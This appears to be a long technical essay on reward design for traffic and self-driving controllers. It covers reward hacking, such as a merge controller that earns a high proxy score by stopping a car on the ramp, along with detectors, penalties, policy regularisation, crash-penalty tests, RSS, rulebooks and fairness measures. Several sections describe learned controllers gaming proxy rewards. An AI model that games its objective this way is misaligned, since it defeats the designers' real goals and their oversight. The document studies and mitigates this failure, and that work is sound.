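Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of their networks, which changed the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks generally scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. For the three harmful traffic proxies, the controller behaved acceptably up to a certain network size and in a qualitatively different way beyond it. Pan and colleagues call this abrupt change a phase transition. A team that tested a small network and saw it merge normally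 would have had little warning of what a larger one would do.

A network's size is only a rough measure of how well a controller can pursue its score, so the experiments also varied other factors. One traffic experiment kept the network the same size and rounded its accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the true reward fell while the proxy score stayed about the same, so anyone watching only the proxy would have missed the decline.

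Pan and colleagues tested whether the proxies were bad measures from the start. They took one policy from the first 1% of training and another from the point where the proxy score was highest, ran each 30 times, and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward. The correlation was clearly positive in most cases, even where reward hacking occurred. The exception was mean speed at the merge, where it was negative.

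*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found a positive correlation between mean speed and short commutes in the same merge simulation. The two results are compatible because the correlation depends on how the cars are driving. Pan and colleagues compared whole runs of controllers in training, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments of human-like driving. Faster traffic usually means shorter journeys when everyone drives normally, but if a controller can park cars on the ramp, it may mean that some of them are out of the way. A designer who checked mean speed against recordings of ordinary traffic would probably conclude, correctly for that traffic, that it was a good measure.

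These are small simulations, and the researchers designed the rewards to fail, so the results don't show how often carefully designed rewards go wrong. Simulated drivers also don't drive around a stopped car or call the operator. A real company would soon notice a vehicle that never left the ramp, but it might take much longer to notice one that waited three minutes when thirty seconds would do. A reward based on average speed could encourage that longer wait too.

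### Detecting a bad policy

Designers often can't measure the true reward, so Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could detect a harmful policy without measuring that reward. They gave the program a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network whose behaviour was acceptable but not optimal. Every ten steps, the program compared the actions the trusted policy would probably take with those of the policy under test. It then summarised the differences over the whole drive by their average or their range.

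The table gives the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. Both columns use the Hellinger distance, a measure of difference. Averages of another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, gave almost the same results on these tests.

| Traffic test | Bad policies | Average difference | Range of differences |
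|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81% | 76% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 9 of 16 | 75% | 57% |
| Merge, wrong concept | 7 of 23 | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 89% | 74% |

No detector did well on every test, and the average difference was little better than guessing for the stopped car. The higher scores are also less impressive than they look. The first row has only three acceptable policies and seven bad ones, so its 81% comes from 21 pairs. Pan and colleagues also report an F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are bad with the share of bad policies that the detector flags. Their best F-1 score for that row is 0.824, the same as a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

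### A penalty for each loophole

The usual response to a failure like this is to add a term to the reward. *Automatic Intersection Management in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning* did so for the automated vehicles that stopped far from the junction. The penalty for stopping with no vehicle in front is proportional to the distance $\delta_i$ from the place where the vehicle should stop:

$$R_{\text{reluctance}}=-0.01\,\max_i\,\delta_i$$

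A vehicle that stands 50 metres back lowers the score by 0.5 at every step, while one that waits at the stop line does not lower it. Automated vehicles can still give way, but they have an incentive to do so at the stop line, where a human driver would. The penalty is a maximum over vehicles, so only the vehicle furthest back counts.

The researchers tested the revised controller at five levels of traffic, with ten simulated runs of each set-up. The number of vehicles that got through rose almost steadily as the share of automated vehicles grew. Human drivers' delays fell nearly as much as those of automated vehicles. Traffic on the main road slowed slightly at partial automation, as the researchers expected, because vehicles with priority sometimes yielded.

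The failure at the junction looks like the one at the merge but has a different cause. Training at the junction had missed a policy with a higher score, so a better algorithm might have solved the problem without any new penalty. At the merge, the policy that stopped the car had the higher score, so better training made stopping more likely.

Recent controllers for merges include terms that should discourage endless waiting. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalises a vehicle if its actions lengthen the queue on the main road before the merge or in the acceleration lane. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a ramp meter with the reward

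$$r=1.5v_m+v_u+0.5v_d-2o_m-o_u-l_q-20C$$

Here $v_m$, $v_u$ and $v_d$ are the speeds at the merge, upstream and downstream, each divided by the free-flow speed. The two $o$ terms are scaled occupancies, and $l_q$ is the share of the ramp that the queue fills. $C$ is zero until the queue fills 90% of the ramp and then rises linearly.

If we leave occupancy aside, raising all three speeds by 30% of the free-flow speed adds 0.9 to the score, and a queue that fills 90% of the ramp subtracts 0.9. A large gain on the freeway can therefore offset the penalty for nearly filling the ramp, and the heavy penalty starts only when the queue grows beyond that point. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that this term doesn't guarantee that the queue will stay off the street behind the ramp. The reward also depends on the length of the queue but not on how long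 each driver has been in it, so a queue that barely moves is penalized no more than one of the same length that moves quickly.

Penalties like these work for loopholes somebody has thought of or seen in a simulation. A more general remedy would have to restrain the controller without relying on a list of what it might do wrong.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues propose such a remedy, based on a new definition of reward hacking. Both start from a base policy, some existing way of driving that people regard as acceptable. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, $r$, with the true reward in the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy:

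$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$$

The correlation requirement excludes scores that were never closely related to the goal. The comparison with the base policy sets a threshold, so a controller that merely performs below its potential is not reward hacking. Earlier researchers looked for proxies that no policy could exploit and found that only the true reward, perhaps rescaled, met the requirement.

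In the merge simulation, human drivers hardly ever stop for good on a ramp. The proxy fails there because the controller enters situations in which nobody had reason to expect speed and travel time to agree. The remedy is to subtract a penalty for spending time in situations that are rare under the base policy:

$$\text{maximise}\quad J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

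$\tilde R$ is the proxy and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation under the base policy. The occupancy measure $\mu$ gives the share of time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, adds up the squared differences between the two policies' shares, each divided by the base policy's share, so a given difference counts for more in situations that are rare under the base policy.

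For example, suppose human drivers spend 1% of their time stationary on a ramp and a controller spends 50% of its time there. If we count only two categories, "stationary on the ramp" and "anything else", the square root of $\chi^2$ is 4.9. If human drivers spent 50% of their time in some situation and the controller spent 99%, the difference would still be 49 percentage points, but the square root of $\chi^2$ would be only 1.0.

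Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy's improvement minus this penalty, suitably scaled, is a lower limit on the improvement in the true reward. If the limit is above zero, the true reward must have improved, even though nobody has measured it. The proof covers only policies that stay out of situations the base policy never enters, and it doesn't guarantee that any policy will get the limit above zero.

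Developers of chatbots already use a related method, which keeps a model's individual responses close to those of an earlier model. In driving, similar actions can lead to very different situations. A car that brakes slightly more than usual at every step may stop where people never do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the situations as well. They can't directly calculate how often each policy reaches each situation, so they train a second network to tell which policy a situation came from and estimate the penalty from its output.

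| Training at the merge | True reward, in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Proxy alone | −57.38 |
| Base policy, no further training | −2.28 |
| Proxy, with actions close to the base policy | −1.29 |
| Proxy, with states and actions close to the base policy | −1.15 |
| True reward itself | −0.93 |

Each trained result is the median of five runs, at whichever strength of penalty worked best. (The units are not seconds. According to Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, who reused this benchmark, the true reward combines commute time with acceleration and the gap to the car in front.)

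Training on the proxy alone gave a result 25 times as bad as the base policy's, even though training began from a copy of that humanlike policy. This result also confirms the one at the merge, although Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted their training settings to make sure that reward hacking would occur without the penalty. With the best penalty, the controller achieved 84% of the improvement over the base policy that training on the true reward would have brought. Most of that came from staying close to the base policy in any form, since keeping only the actions close did almost as well. But in the same team's simulation of blood-sugar control, where small differences in dosing build up over time, keeping only the actions close brought no improvement over the base policy.

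### What it costs to trust ordinary driving

The base policy at the merge imitates the Intelligent Driver Model. Results for different penalty strengths show that the more closely a controller has to follow this policy, the less it can improve on it.

| Penalty $\lambda$, as a share of $\sigma$ | Median true reward, in thousands | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −54.35 | 2.81 |
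| 10% | −1.35 | 30.28 |
| 20% | −1.15 | 0.06 |
| 50% | −1.38 | 0.29 |
| 100% | −1.85 | 0.29 |

At 5% the penalty hardly helps. At 10% the median looks fine, but the spread is so large that at least one run must have failed badly. The best setting, 20%, is the one the formula gives for a correlation of 0.98. A designer who knew only that the correlation was positive would have to set the penalty to 100%, and the controller would achieve about a third of the possible improvement instead of 84%.

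Laidlaw and colleagues could pick 20% because they had the true reward to check against. Liu and colleagues object that designers can't do this in practice, since they use a proxy precisely because they don't have the true reward. The objection seems right about the 84%, but it matters less for the basic claim, because even the most cautious setting beat the base policy and avoided the disaster.

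Using human driving as the base can also penalize useful behavior that is rare among people, a drawback the merge benchmark doesn't measure. Suppose people in dense traffic spend 1% of their time with a very long gap ahead, and a wave-smoothing controller spends 50% of its time that way. The square root of $\chi^2$ is 4.9, the same as for the car parked on the ramp. The penalty depends on how unusual a situation is, not on whether it is harmful. If the controllers on Interstate 24 were useful, it was because they drove in a way that people rarely do.

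The penalty also doesn't discourage bad habits that are common among human drivers. If most drivers in the base policy follow too closely, a controller can do the same without penalty, even though short gaps help cause the traffic waves it is supposed to prevent. And since the definition compares total returns, a policy that beats human driving overall doesn't count as reward hacking, even if drivers on one ramp do much worse than before.

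On a freeway, a hand-written controller such as FollowerStopper, which damped traffic waves with real drivers on a ring road, could replace the human base policy. So could the previous version of a learned controller, once engineers have tested it on the road. Long gaps would then be ordinary under the base policy, and the penalty would mostly discourage behaviour that neither people nor the tested controller had shown. This seems better where such a controller exists, but each new version could then differ from the last only by a limited amount.

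### Repairs and replications since 2025

Liu and colleagues retrained the merge controller with Laidlaw and colleagues' method and found that it still sometimes entered situations that never occur under the base policy, which the proof does not cover. They attribute this to the second network, which gets too little training to recognise such situations reliably. When they trained it more thoroughly, the controller spent much less time in them.

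Their own method searches all possible true rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy for the one under which the current policy does worst, then trains the policy to do as well as possible under that reward. A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as commute time, speed and acceleration. Designers can then see from the worst-case weights which quantity the controller is most likely to sacrifice.

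In the merge simulation, both versions had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and similar results on the true reward. This is encouraging, but a better worst-case score is expected because the method trains directly for it. Liu and colleagues also excluded drives that entered situations unknown to the base policy when they calculated that score. The variant lost some of its advantage when the true reward included a quantity missing from its list. This is a serious weakness for traffic, because the trouble at the merge began with a missing quantity, commute time. The designer also still has to choose a correlation. Liu and colleagues used 0.3 for traffic because it gave the best worst-case result, and they say there is no principled way to choose it yet.

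A different approach is to correct the proxy itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a controller on the faulty reward and show its drives next to drives by a reference policy. Somebody says which of each pair is better, and a network learns a correction $g$ to add to the proxy:

$$\hat r=\hat r_{\text{proxy}}+g$$

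The researchers then retrain the controller on the corrected reward and repeat the process. At the merge, a person would compare a recording of a car stuck on the ramp with one in which everyone gets through, and would presumably choose the second. The correction could then fix the ranking by raising the good drive's score or lowering the bad one's. The method favours lowering the bad one's, on the assumption that faulty rewards usually score something harmful too highly. It also leaves the proxy largely unchanged where it already ranks the drives correctly.

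Unlike a penalty for straying from a trusted policy, repairing the reward doesn't require a very good reference policy, because the policy serves mainly as a contrast. On reward-hacking benchmarks introduced by Pan and colleagues, the repaired rewards did as well as or better than the alternatives tested, and they needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated those comparisons with a formula instead of collecting them from people. The formula uses the true reward, which always includes the ramp, and usually favours the better drive. A person who watches twenty cars flow smoothly along a highway might well overlook the one stopped on the ramp, and the correction would then teach the controller that stopping it was fine.

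## Safety as a penalty, a constraint or a higher-ranked rule

Most reward functions for driving subtract points for a crash, much as they do for delay or discomfort. The number of points determines how much danger is worth accepting to save time. Designers can instead set a limit on danger that the controller must stay within, whatever else it gains, or rank safety above speed so that no time saved can make up for breaking a safety rule.

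### How often a reward function accepts a crash

Knox and colleagues devised a test of crash penalties that needs no training or simulation. It compares the total reward, $G$, for three outcomes: the car stays parked, completes its trip, or drives well until it crashes halfway. Suppose a car that sets off completes its trip with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes. Driving and staying parked are equally good under the reward function when

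$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{done}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

The ratio $p/(1-p)$ is the number of completed trips per crash. If a trip is $L$ kilometres long, the car also covers half that distance on the trip that ends in a crash, so the distance per crash is

$$D=L\left(\frac{G_{\text{parked}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{done}}-G_{\text{parked}}}+\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

For example, suppose staying parked scores 0, a completed 10 km trip scores 100, and a trip that ends in a crash scores −1,000. Then $D$ is 10 km × 10.5, or 105 km, so a car that crashed every 110 km would outscore a parked one. To require 500,000 km per crash, the designer would have to score a crash at about −5 million. Penalizing the car for standing still lets driving outscore parking even when crashes are more frequent. If staying parked scores −50 instead of 0, $D$ falls from 105 km to 68 km.

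Knox and colleagues examined ten published reward functions in detail and could test nine of them for whether they score crashing halfway through a trip above staying parked. Seven did, including one for a racing video game, which the researchers say should not be judged by real-world standards. The other two scored staying parked higher, but even the strictest of the nine would rate driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager. The researchers estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the US rate for drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37 to account for alcohol.

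Some of the penalties are remarkably small. In a 2019 reward function for city driving by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, a car earns almost 5 points every tenth of a second at its best speed and loses 10 for a collision. A crash therefore costs about as much as a fifth of a second of good driving earns. The strictest reward function, from a planner called LeTS-Drive, has a much larger penalty that grows with speed, but it also subtracts points for every moment on the road. On its 40-metre drives, a completed trip scores about −31, two minutes of standing still −120, and a crash at the average speed about −2,340. It therefore accepts a crash roughly every kilometre. (Knox and colleagues print −516 for the crash, which leaves out the speed term and would give 200 metres.)

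A car trained with a reward function that fails the test won't necessarily learn to crash on purpose, because completing the trip usually scores even higher. But the reward function encourages the car to take risks for small gains. In the 10 km example, a crash scores 1,100 points less than arriving, so a 1-in-2,000 chance of crashing is worth taking to earn one extra point. With the larger penalty, the chance would have to be below one in five million.

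### Why designers keep the penalty low

All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This method tends to favour low collision penalties because a high penalty can result in a car that learns not to move. In the 10 km example, a car that crashes on half its trips early in training averages −450 points, so it scores higher by staying parked, and it learns nothing about driving while parked.

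Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't think it justifies a permanently low penalty. Designers could start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves. To find that value, they could express every term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which puts a one-in-a-million chance of a death at $11.60. Designers could then compare that sum with the value of passengers' time.

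Later reward functions don't seem to have changed much. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite a dozen publications that use a fixed collision penalty, which treats a scrape at walking pace like a fatal crash. Kumar and colleagues' 2026 formula also has a fixed penalty. Some reward functions improve on this by penalising collisions with pedestrians more heavily, or by making the penalty grow with speed. Abouelazm and colleagues didn't calculate how many crashes each function would allow, so it is unclear whether the typical penalty has risen. They warn that the old failure remains possible. For instance, if a car loses one point a second and 50 for a collision, it scores higher by hitting an obstacle in its path than by waiting behind it for more than 50 seconds.

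They recommend adding a continuous term for risky driving, such as a penalty for a short time to collision, so that the algorithm has something to learn from before a crash happens. Knox and colleagues are wary of such terms because they reward a way of driving instead of its result. They found them in 13 of 19 publications, including a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Both arguments have some force, since crashes are too rare to teach a careful driver much. A sensible compromise is to train with the extra term but judge the finished controller without it, and Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately.

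### A limit on danger

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable amount of danger instead of a price for it. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, $J_R$, among those whose expected cost, $J_C$, stays within a limit $d$:

$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

The cost could be the number of crashes per trip. A common method subtracts $\lambda J_C$ from the reward and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ during training:

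$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left[0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. $\lambda$ rises when the car crashes too often and falls when it is safer than required, so it works like a crash penalty that is adjusted automatically during training. Because $\lambda$ keeps rising while the car still drives poorly, the car may learn to stay parked, as it can under a heavy penalty.

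The limit is easier to explain to the public than a penalty of 5 million points, but it is hard to check. Suppose the limit is one crash per 500,000 km. A training run of 2,000 trips of 10 km each covers 20,000 km. Over that distance, a car that crashes ten times as often as the limit allows would still have about a two-in-three chance of not crashing. In practice, designers therefore have to limit something more common, such as close approaches.

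An average limit also allows uneven behaviour. If the limit is five close approaches per 1,000 km, a controller can meet it by having none on half its trips and ten per 1,000 km on the rest. Because $J_C$ is an average over simulated drives, the method also relies on simulated drivers making the same mistakes as real ones, about as often.

Real-world testing can't easily replace the simulator. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the human rate at one fatality per million hours of driving and argue that the public will expect automated vehicles to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and developers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. They also explain that a simulator that predicts crashes well for one policy may fail for the next,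 because the new policy might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and nobody would have had a reason to simulate that confusion.

A fail-safe override, like the hand-written one in Lichtlé and colleagues' Interstate 24 controller, avoids some of these problems by checking each action as the car drives. Its designers must assume how bad other drivers' mistakes can be, but they don't need to know how often those mistakes happen.

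### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose such a set of assumptions, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car surrounded by other vehicles may be hit whatever it does, so RSS guarantees only that the car will never cause a crash and will allow for other people's reasonable mistakes.

Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

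Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$. During the response time, the rear car may still be accelerating, at up to $a_{\max}$, and it then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$. The first three terms add up the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last subtracts the distance the front car travels before it stops. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. (*Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) describes $a_{\max}$ as the front vehicle's acceleration, but in the formula it belongs to the rear one.)

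*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that the car doesn't have to guess what other road users intend, because the formula uses the worst case. If the distance becomes too short, the car has to make a "proper response", which here means braking after the response time. If a collision follows, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible. When two cars drive towards each other in one lane, they share the responsibility. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives separate safety theorems for traffic in the same and in opposite directions.

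The distance depends heavily on the numbers in the formula. The table below assumes two cars at 30 m/s, a response time of half a second and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s². The last column gives the flow if every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the minimum distance.

| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Minimum distance | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
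| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m | 1,280 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m | 2,450 |
| 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 20 m | 4,260 |

An engineer could therefore more than triple the road's capacity by changing two assumptions and still call the result "safe". The simulated human driver described earlier follows about 25 metres behind at 20 m/s, which is too close under the first row's assumptions (40 metres required) but not under the second row's (22 metres). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that developers should settle these values with regulators. That seems right, since choosing the values sets the trade-off between safety and traffic flow, which the formula might appear to avoid.

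No choice of values covers every case. The first two rows are based on the front car travelling 56 metres before it stops, but a car that hits a stationary lorry stops much sooner. RSS also assumes that the car's sensors have measured distances and speeds correctly, though Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors in a separate part of their design. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) notes that RSS rules out all collisions only if everyone on the road follows its rules, which human drivers in mixed traffic will not do.

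Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no learned driving policy that used RSS in its reward. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* uses RSS to train a program that searches for dangerous test scenarios, not a driving policy. RSS normally works as a separate layer that checks what the planner proposes. A learned controller may then come to depend on the layer and drive carelessly, because the layer always brakes in time. Lichtlé and colleagues' penalty for leaving the allowed range of gaps discourages this.

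### Ranked rules

The developers of the self-driving cars at nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, took a different approach. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a list of rules in order of priority. Each rule $r$ assigns a number to a possible outcome $x$, which includes the movements of everyone on the scene. Zero means full compliance, and a larger number means a worse violation. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, some higher-ranked rule favours $x$:

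$$r(x)>r(y)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{there is a rule } r'>r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

If the designer ranks all the rules, outcomes are compared the way words are put in alphabetical order. The highest rule on which two outcomes differ determines which is better, however large the differences on lower rules. A weighted sum can reproduce this ranking only if violations come in steps, because no finite weight is enough when violations can be arbitrarily small. For example, if the smallest possible violation counts as 0.01 and speed can add at most 100 points to a trip's score, a weight above 10,000 ensures that the penalty for any violation outweighs the gain from speed.

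For cases where a car has to break a rule, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a speeding violation by its duration and a collision by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Slowing down before an unavoidable collision then reduces the penalty, whereas a fixed crash penalty would be the same at any speed.

One of their examples has an obstacle in the car's lane. The table is a simplified version, with three options.

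| Option | Still blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| Cross the line to go round it | No | Yes | No |

The rule against staying blocked ranks highest. If keeping to the lane ranks above keeping clear of the obstacle, the car squeezes past within its lane. If the order is reversed, it crosses the lane line. The designer can also leave those two rules unranked, which makes either manoeuvre acceptable.

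Ranking can have harsher consequences when every option ends in a collision. Censi and colleagues describe a car that can either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They put avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ahead of avoiding those caused by others, so the car stays in its lane. That is reasonable in their example, but under a strict ranking by fault, the car would also choose a severe collision caused by someone else over a slight scrape that was its own fault.

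### Whether strict ranking leads to paralysis

A controller that ranks safety above every other objective might keep the car parked, depending on what the safety rule measures, because a parked car almost never causes a crash.

Censi and colleagues' rules score outcomes. A trip without a collision and a car that stays parked both score zero on the collision rule, so a lower-ranked rule, such as the one about making progress, can decide between them. Their method forbids no outcome, so if every option breaks a rule, the car picks the least bad one instead of freezing. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) calls this choosing the "lesser evil". A bad ranking can still leave the car stuck. If a broken-down van leaves no room to pass within the lane, and the rule about lane lines ranks above the one about staying blocked, the car would wait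 behind the van indefinitely.

A more serious problem is that the outcome of a manoeuvre is uncertain, so a real car has to work with the probability of a collision. If the highest-ranked rule is scored by that probability, any reduction in it outweighs any delay. Suppose merging now carries a 0.5-in-a-million chance of a crash and waiting another minute would reduce it to 0.4 in a million. The car would wait, and after that minute it would face a similar choice.

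A threshold $\varepsilon$ can prevent this:

$$r(x)=\max\left[0,\;P(\text{crash})-\varepsilon\right]$$

With a threshold of one in a million, both chances count as zero and the car merges now. If a 10 km trip includes 20 such manoeuvres, each with a risk exactly at the threshold, the car will crash on average once every 500,000 km. As with the crash penalty, the designer has decided how much risk a journey is worth, but openly and in units that people can discuss. The car can still accept any risk up to the threshold to save a single second, so the lower-ranked rules should probably include some preference for less risk.

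METRANS's *Research Projects* describes a risk threshold that changes with waiting time. A car would first look for a gap with no collision risk under its risk index. If it found none within a certain time, it would accept only a fraction of the risk that human drivers accept. This should keep traffic moving, but a car on a busy road would reach the looser limit more often.

Priorities can also vary with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software based on ranked rules, groups similar rules so that a designer can reorder whole groups at once. For example, an ambulance on duty may put progress above the rules of the road and drive against traffic for a short distance. *ScenicRules* also gives the example of dense traffic, where hesitation at a busy junction can cause confusion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly say that overly defensive driving confuses human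 drivers and blocks traffic.

Penalties and rankings can also be combined. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats the weighted sum as a rulebook in which all the rules have the same rank, and a strict ranking as the opposite extreme. A designer could put collisions in the top rank and a weighted sum of delay, comfort and fuel below it. This seems the most sensible arrangement, because few people would object to trading fuel against comfort at a fixed rate.

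### How much traffic performance safety costs

To use any of these methods, a designer needs to know how much speed or throughput they must give up for a given amount of safety. One way to find out is to train many controllers and plot their results. The Pareto frontier is the set of controllers that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. In *Learning to Trade Off Performance and Safety in Mixed Autonomy Traffic*, a master's-level study at MIT, Ding (2024) used reinforcement learning to produce such frontiers automatically for four traffic scenarios, all based on established mixed-traffic benchmarks.

 

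In the abstract, the second goal is only "driving safety". A simulated frontier needs a measurable surrogate for crashes on that axis, and the frontier's shape depends on which surrogate the researcher picks. The usual choice is time to collision. Another is the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, which is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. A car that closes at 5 m/s on another 20 metres ahead has four seconds to collision, and so does one that closes at 10 m/s from 40 metres. But the first needs to brake at only 0.6 m/s² and the second at 1.25 m/s². A car that follows five metres behind another at the same high speed is too close by the RSS distance, but neither of the other measures shows this because the gap isn't closing.

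*CARL* (2024) used both surrogates on a simulated ring with 22 vehicles. It trained one controller for efficiency and another for safety, then tested each by disturbing the traffic for six minutes. It measured efficiency over all the vehicles but took the safety figures from the worst-placed automated vehicle, or from the worst-placed of all 22 vehicles in the all-human baseline. This comparison favours the learned controllers, since the worst of 22 drivers will usually look more dangerous than a single car even if they all drive equally well. It also leaves out the risk to human drivers behind the automated car.

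Counting crashes directly avoids having to choose a surrogate measure. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this in simulation, where the count is only as realistic as the simulated drivers' mistakes.

### Scores that multiply safety by progress

Benchmarks for planning software have to combine safety and progress too. NAVSIM, a widely used one, replays short recorded scenes and scores the path that a planner proposes. Its first version multiplies two safety scores by a weighted average:

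$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. An at-fault collision with another vehicle makes NC zero, so nothing else in that scene can make up for it. Progress in other scenes can, however, because the final result is an average across scenes. A plan with 80% progress and full marks on the other measures scores 0.917, and raising its progress to 90% adds 0.042. A planner that made this improvement in 23 scenes but caused a collision in one additional scene would have a higher average score than before.

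The table shows the results that *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports for three planners on this version. All three score 100 for comfort.

| Planner | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 |
| Hydra-MDP++ (larger image network) | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 85.7 | 91.0 |
| FlowR2A | 98.8 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 92.8 |

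FlowR2A has the highest total score, although it leaves the drivable area slightly more often than Hydra-MDP++. Its collision score means that at least 1.2% of its plans involve an at-fault collision. That is far too high for a car on the road without a further safety check, though it isn't a crash rate for ordinary driving, because the plans cover only four seconds of selected scenes.

Li and colleagues also found that requesting a higher score can make driving worse. They trained their planner on thousands of possible paths and their simulated scores, so that it could generate a path to match a requested score. The best-scoring paths often lie just inside the safety limits, where a little more progress would mean a collision or a wheel off the road. When the researchers requested higher scores from an early version, it produced more aggressive paths that crossed those limits, and its overall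 results fell. They corrected this by giving the planner more detailed safety information for each moment of the path, and by adding a little random noise to the progress and total scores during training so that it relied less on those scores.

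## Fairness in waiting time and in risk

A controller can lower the average delay on a road and still keep the same few drivers waiting every day, as some ramp meters did. It can also reduce crashes while shifting some of the remaining risk from the automated vehicle's passengers to cyclists. Delay and risk need separate measures, because a driver can make up lost minutes on another day but may never recover from a serious injury.

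### One junction, three plans

Suppose 1,200 cars an hour reach a junction from a main road and 60 from a side road, and a controller can run the junction in three ways. In plan A, main-road drivers wait 10 seconds each and side-road drivers wait 180. In plan B, main-road drivers wait 20 seconds and side-road drivers wait 40. In plan C, everybody waits 60 seconds.

The simplest rule picks the plan with the lowest sum of waits, which also has the lowest average. The worst-off rule looks only at the longest wait and picks the plan that makes it shortest. Between these two lies a family of objectives called α-fair, which network engineers devised for sharing out data rates. Adapted to waits, they minimise

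$$\sum_i\frac{w_i^{\,1+\alpha}}{1+\alpha}$$

where $w_i$ is driver $i$'s wait and the designer chooses $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$ this is the plain sum. At $\alpha=1$ each wait counts by its square, as in the earlier example of a penalty on ramp delay. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the objective approaches the worst-off rule.

An inequality index measures only how unequal drivers' waits are. The Gini coefficient, for example, is the average absolute difference between the waits of two randomly chosen drivers, divided by twice the average wait. It is 0 when everyone waits equally long and close to 1 when one driver out of many does all the waiting.

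| Measure to minimise | Plan A (10 s and 180 s) | Plan B (20 s and 40 s) | Plan C (60 s and 60 s) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 18.1 s | 21.0 s | 60 s | A |
| Longest wait | 180 s | 40 s | 60 s | B |
| Average squared wait ($\alpha=1$) | 1,638 s² | 457 s² | 3,600 s² | B |
| Gini coefficient | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0 | C |

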